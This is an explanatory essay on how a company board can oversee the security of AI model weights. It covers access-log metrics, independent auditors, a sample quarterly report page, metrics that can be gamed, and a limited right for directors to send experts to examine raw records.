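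Outside auditors know the systems less well than the staff do and may hope for more work from the company, so the test requires only some of the evidence to come from outside the company. The committee, rather than the head of security, should choose the auditors.

### A decision that depends on the answer

Before each quarter begins, the committee should write down what it would do if a figure turned out much worse than expected. For example, it might decide to pay for more reviewers if the current ones caught fewer than 15 of 20 planted tests. *Red Flags Everywhere!*, advice to directors from the law firm Morrison Foerster, recommends something similar for AI risks in general. It says companies should define the events that trigger a report to the board, decide who must make the report and when, and test that the reporting works.

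The number of log lines fails this test because directors would do the same thing whether they heard that the log had grown by 1.4 billion lines or by 2.8 billion.

A figure belongs in the report if it could lead directors to make a decision, even an unlikely one. This makes the rule less likely to exclude a figure that later turns out to be important. For example, the number of reads by identities outside the approved group should be zero every quarter, but directors should still see it because a single such read would require immediate action.

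### Ten questions

The table applies the tests to ten questions that directors might ask.

| Question | Terms to fix | Outside evidence | Decision that could depend on it | Source of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where do readable copies exist, and what share is logged? | What counts as a place | Auditors' search for missing places | Whether to pay for more logging | Auditor |
| How many identities can read them, and what changed? | Which model, and what counts as reading | Auditors rerun the proof | Whether to accept a new identity | Report |
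| How many sessions stay unexplained, and for how long? | What counts as an explanation | Auditors recheck some closed cases | Whether to add reviewers | Report |
| Who approved new purposes, rule changes and emergency access? | Which approvals count | A log that approvers can't edit | Whether to take away someone's power to approve | Report |
| What share of planted tests was caught? | How quickly reviewers must notice | Outsiders design the tests | Whether to change the review methods | Auditor |
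| What did the sample find, and who drew it? | What counts as a fault | Outsiders draw the sample | Whether to tighten the controls | Auditor |
| Was this particular read legitimate? | What records must show | Auditor's investigation | Whether to discipline someone | Auditor, in part |
| Should this class of purpose be allowed at all? | Exactly what the purpose covers | Advice only | The question is itself a decision | Directors' judgement |
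| Have the weights been stolen? | What counts as theft | None that could prove a "no" | Whether to warn the public and the authorities | No log |
| Would a state attacker who controlled the logging system be seen? | What the attacker can do | Records the attacker can't reach | Whether to pay for separate records | No log |

### What a report can answer

The question directors can get answered most reliably is which identities can read the main model, because auditors can quickly rerun the proof behind the answer. The list is also short enough for directors to ask about each name. The report has to include the number of places that enforce the access rules, since the proof covers only those places.

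Directors need to know how many cases of unexplained sessions are open and how old each case is. The laboratory should measure age from the time of the session. If age were measured from when a reviewer opened the case, a session that waited six days for review would look six days newer than it was.

A list of approvals mainly helps directors find people who held two roles, such as a manager who approved a purpose they also owned. The list does not show whether the approver thought about the decision, but the approval times can help. If the head of security approved 41 rule changes within ten minutes, a director could reasonably doubt that anybody had read them.

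### What needs an auditor

The coverage figure in a report depends on a list of places, and the people who compile that list would look bad if it were incomplete. An auditor should therefore search for places that are not on it.

Planted tests and sampled audits depend on independence in the same way. If the reviewers' own manager designed the tests or drew the sample, good results might only mean that the manager chose easy cases.

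A director who hears about a suspicious read will want to know whether it was legitimate. An auditor can sometimes show that it was not, but can't rule out a hidden purpose behind a read that looks innocent. Each investigation takes about four hours, so directors should ask this question only when the answer would change what they do. The 12 unexplained sessions are the obvious candidates.

### What no log can answer

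Suppose a cloud company offers to run the example laboratory's main model in its own data centres, which would mean giving it a complete copy. The laboratory would have to decide whether to allow that purpose. Its logs can show that it already makes 60 conversions a quarter, each producing another full copy, and how many of those conversions auditors found faulty, but not whether the extra revenue is worth letting another company hold the weights.

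NACD gives this kind of decision to the board, which works with managers to define how much risk the company will accept, and what types. It also encourages boards to ask for risks in financial terms. For weights, such an estimate could mislead because it leaves out the harm a thief could do to other people with the model, which is much of the reason to protect weights. For example, a 1% yearly chance of losing a model that cost $200 million to train comes to $2 million a year, which might look small beside the revenue from the cloud company.

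If directors ask whether the weights have been stolen, evidence can prove that they have but can't rule it out. Finding a copy on an outsider's computer would prove a theft, while a clean log only makes theft less likely. Suppose the laboratory's detector notices 90% of the thefts that leave usable records, and a thief is equally likely to take the weights from any of ten places, eight of which are logged. The chance of noticing a theft is then 72%. If directors had put the chance of a theft that quarter at 1%, ending the quarter with no unresolved suspicious sessions would lower it to about 0.3%.

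Even that is optimistic, because a thief who knew which two places lacked usable logs would choose one of them, and finding no theft that quarter would then be no evidence against one. Managers can accurately tell the board that they found no theft, but they should not say that none happened.

An attacker who controlled the logging system could delete lines or write false ones, so directors could learn nothing about that attacker from a normal log. NACD reports that groups linked to foreign states stayed undetected in US energy, water and telecommunications networks for more than two years, long enough for a board that met quarterly to read eight reports that showed no intrusion.

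Directors can still ask the narrower question of which separate records would differ from an altered log, and when somebody last compared them with the log. The records might include a network provider's count of outgoing data, or a copy of the identity server's list kept by another team. Outside testers could also take control of the logging system in an exercise, send out a harmless file as large as the model, and see whether anyone noticed. This would pass all three tests, but it would show only how the laboratory fared against those testers, who may be much less capable than a state.

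### A one-page quarterly report

NACD suggests a two-page memo and a dashboard on cyber risk for every board meeting. Weight security could take up one page of that. The table drafts that page for the invented quarter, with a question for directors to ask about each line.

| Line | This quarter | What a director should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 8 of the 10 places that hold readable copies produce usable logs | Which two don't, and who looked for an eleventh? |
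| Identities that can read the main model | 10, up from 9; 8 of the 10 places enforce the access rules | Are these the same eight places that produce usable logs? |
| Unexplained sessions | 300 of 29,880; 288 since explained, 12 open | How old is each open case, and who is investigating it? |
| Anomalies | 30; 27 explained, 3 open (included in the 12), the oldest for 41 days | How many would last quarter's threshold have flagged? |
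| Longest delay before review | 6 days | How much of the model could a thief have sent out in that time? |
| Rule changes | 120; 75 allowed nothing new, the head of security approved 41, and 4 came to the board | Did anyone approve a change to their own access? |
| Emergency access | 38 sessions, all with incident tickets | Which kinds of emergency happened three times or more? |
| Planted tests | Reviewers caught 18 of 20 | What did the two missed tests have in common? |
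| Sampled audits | Outsiders drew 299 sessions; auditors found 3 faults, all among the 150 with new destinations | Did one mistake cause all three? |
| Theft | None found | Where could a theft have left no record? |
| Decisions requested | Money to log the two missing places; two exceptions extended beyond 90 days | What could go wrong if we wait a quarter? |

The answers to some of these questions would change how a director reads the page. If the eight places that enforce the rules are not the same eight that produce usable logs, as few as six might do both. If last quarter's threshold would have flagged about 90 sessions instead of 30, the lower count does not mean the quarter was quieter. A thief using the spare 8 GB a day under the limit on outgoing data could have sent 48 GB in six days, about a quarter of a compressed copy of the weights.

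The page also omits the ages of the nine open cases that aren't anomalies, giving only the age of the oldest of the three open anomalies. One of those nine cases could be 80 days old. A director can find out by asking for the ages of all 12 cases, and the laboratory should include them in the next report.

The auditors deliberately examined a larger share of the riskier sessions, so three faults in 299 audits don't mean that 1% of all sessions are faulty. Twenty planted tests are too few to reveal a small change in the catch rate, so catching 19 next quarter wouldn't be good evidence that reviewers had improved.

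### The same quarter with a smaller denominator

Suppose the two places without usable logs are buffers in the memory of training machines. The head of security could replace the first few lines of the report with this invented paragraph:

> Logging now covers 100% of the systems that store our model weights, up from 80% last quarter. We have explained 99.96% of access sessions. Reviewers found no evidence of theft.

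Nothing at the laboratory has improved. Managers reclassified the buffers from storage to temporary memory, removed them from the list, and divided eight by eight instead of by ten. Each sentence is accurate under the new definition. The second one also becomes more reassuring than it should be, because a reader will assume that the 99.96% covers every copy of the weights. It doesn't cover the copies in the buffers, which produce no sessions to explain.

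The change is easy to spot if the report gives counts. Eight places produced usable logs last quarter and eight do now, so the rise can only have come from a smaller total. A director could then ask what left the list and whether it still holds a readable copy. Removing a place is legitimate if it no longer holds weights, but in this case the buffers still hold the whole model.

The head of security may not have meant to mislead anyone. An engineer might sincerely think that "systems that store our weights" excludes a buffer. The laboratory therefore needs to define its terms before it knows which definition would make it look better.

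### Targets that people can meet without improving security

Once a target affects someone's pay or reputation, that person has a reason to meet it by whatever means is easiest. Economists call the resulting problem Goodhart's law.

Broad purposes are the most damaging example for weight access. Suppose the laboratory rewards managers for raising the share of sessions that match the purpose register from 99% to 99.9%. The easiest way is to add an entry called "research" that lets any research identity load the main model onto any machine at any time. This would raise the match rate by making the register less informative. The entry would match all of the quarter's 9,000 research and evaluation loads. Many of the 300 unexplained sessions would then count as matched, possibly including some of the 12 that nobody could account for.

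To discourage this, the laboratory could report the share of sessions that match its broadest entry, which would be about 30% (9,000 of 29,880) for the "research" entry. The table lists this target and four others, with figures that would show whether the laboratory had met them the easy way.

| Target | Way to meet it without improving security | Figure to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer unexplained sessions | Write broader purposes | Share of sessions that match the broadest entry |
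| Every case closed within 30 days | Accept a weak explanation on day 29 | Share of closed cases that auditors would reopen |
| 90% of planted tests caught | Stage easier tests | Catch rate for kinds of test that reviewers haven't seen before |
| 95% coverage | Count the eight logged places as 38 smaller ones, which gives 38 of 40 | Names of the places without usable logs |
| Fewer emergency accesses | Turn common emergencies into standing purposes | New purposes that resemble past emergencies |

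Some of NACD's sample targets have the same weakness. One is for fewer than 2% of employees to click on a link in a fake phishing email, which a security team could achieve by sending more obvious fakes. Another is for fewer than 5% of critical vulnerabilities to be over 30 days old, which the team could achieve by relabelling old ones as less serious. The targets may still be useful in companies where nobody is tempted to game them, but directors can't tell from the percentages whether theirs is such a company.

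The laboratory still needs some targets, because without them managers might let problems drift for years. It could set deadlines for specific work, such as producing usable logs from both buffers by the end of next quarter, and an auditor could check whether they were met. Figures such as the number of unexplained sessions are better reported without a target, and a target of zero would be the worst choice. Some innocent sessions will always lack a record, so staff could reach zero only by accepting poor explanations or by moving their work to places the log doesn't cover.

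### Should directors see only summaries?

NACD is the main advocate of giving boards summaries. Its handbook says the board should set strategy and decide how much risk to accept, while managers run the controls and translate technical data into business terms. Directors "need not engage with deep technical indicators" and should not be overwhelmed with data. A&O Shearman's *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026) divides the work similarly. Boards oversee strategy, the acceptable level of risk and the main resources, and should expect advice on how managers are implementing controls. The firm also warns that impractical, resource-heavy governance can paralyse a business.

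One reason for this division is that directors have little time, and NACD says many still receive cybersecurity updates that are too technical to use. Another is that directors who investigated sessions themselves would be doing the managers' job and could no longer judge independently how well it was done.

But summaries are often poor. In surveys that NACD cites, 43% of directors at public companies and 56% at private ones called it very or extremely important to improve managers' reporting on cyber risk. NACD recommends better summaries and says boards "can consider" independent experts. It may matter that two of the three people who wrote its guidance on board measures are heads of security, whose own work boards would judge by those measures.

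The opposing position is that directors need a guaranteed right to send their own expert to the raw records. The nearest established practice is internal audit. Gomez and colleagues explain that professional standards expect internal auditors, who report directly to the board, to have unrestricted access to the data, systems and people they need. Without enough access, auditors can offer only "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion, and must explain what evidence was missing. The law firm Goodwin (2026) argues that directors could use AI tools to "interrogate the record directly" and so better meet their duty to be informed. Goodwin is discussing AI tools for boards in general, not weight logs. Neither source proposes letting directors send in an expert whenever they choose, but their reasoning supports some version of that right.

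Gomez and colleagues also give examples of problems that reviewers can miss if they examine only documents. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had written risk registers and incident procedures, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Boeing had written procedures for the 737 MAX, but auditors found that staff systematically failed to follow them. At the example laboratory, an expert who could see the full list of places would discover the missing buffers at once, but a director who had joined after the change and saw only the reassuring paragraph would have no reason to suspect they existed.

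### The security cost of raw records

Gomez and colleagues put system logs in the highest category of security risk, alongside the weights. A thief could use the logs to work out which copies have no usable records. Each additional reader is another person an intelligence service could bribe or hack. A director might also have ties to a competitor, so giving every director an unlimited right to read the logs would multiply the risk.

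The company can reduce the risk without refusing access. Gomez and colleagues describe clean rooms, isolated working environments where an auditor can examine records but can't connect to an outside network or export data. The company disables copying and pasting, external drives and screen capture, and logs everything the auditor does. It can also limit how long access lasts and how many records the auditor may request. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the private reasoning of two of its models.

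OpenAI has since gone further and will give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a company can let outsiders see checkpoints, which contain the weights, it is hard to argue that no outsider could safely see the access log. But OpenAI made these agreements itself, and they concern how its models behave and how well its safeguards work. They don't give its directors a way to check what managers have told them.

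Boards can also find their own advisers. Nvidia's board created a committee on national security and export controls in November 2026. The committee will hear from the company's internal teams and is due to work with independent experts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Board Forms National Security, Export Control Panel* (2026). The article does not say whether those experts will see the company's raw records.

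Another objection is that an outside expert may misread the records. An expert who didn't know that the laboratory's training job restarts eight times a day might report eight unexplained copies of the model. The expert should therefore work with an internal auditor who knows the systems, but write the conclusions alone.

### A limited right of access

Directors should normally read summaries, but when they doubt one, asking managers for a better summary doesn't resolve the doubt. The example laboratory should therefore give the committee a guaranteed but narrow right, in its charter, to send an expert to examine the records.

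The laboratory could check the backgrounds of three experts in advance, so that nobody has to argue about clearance in a crisis. Any two committee members could send one of them, and managers could not refuse. The expert would work in a clean room on the laboratory's premises and report directly to the committee. They would see logs, tickets and network records, but never the weights. Repeating 20 audits at four hours each would take 80 hours, so access could expire after two or three weeks.

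This would be too slow to stop most thefts. A thief could send out a compressed copy of the model in 25 days, and the expert might not start until the copying had finished. The right is useful for checking whether the quarterly reports are accurate, and managers will probably write the reports more carefully if they know someone may check them.

Directors might still hesitate to send an expert, because doing so looks like an accusation. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, he returned within days, and Stokel-Walker notes that most of the directors who had removed him then left. Directors who expect to lose a confrontation may avoid starting one. The committee should therefore send an expert once a year, whether or not it suspects anything, so that a visit is as routine as a financial audit.
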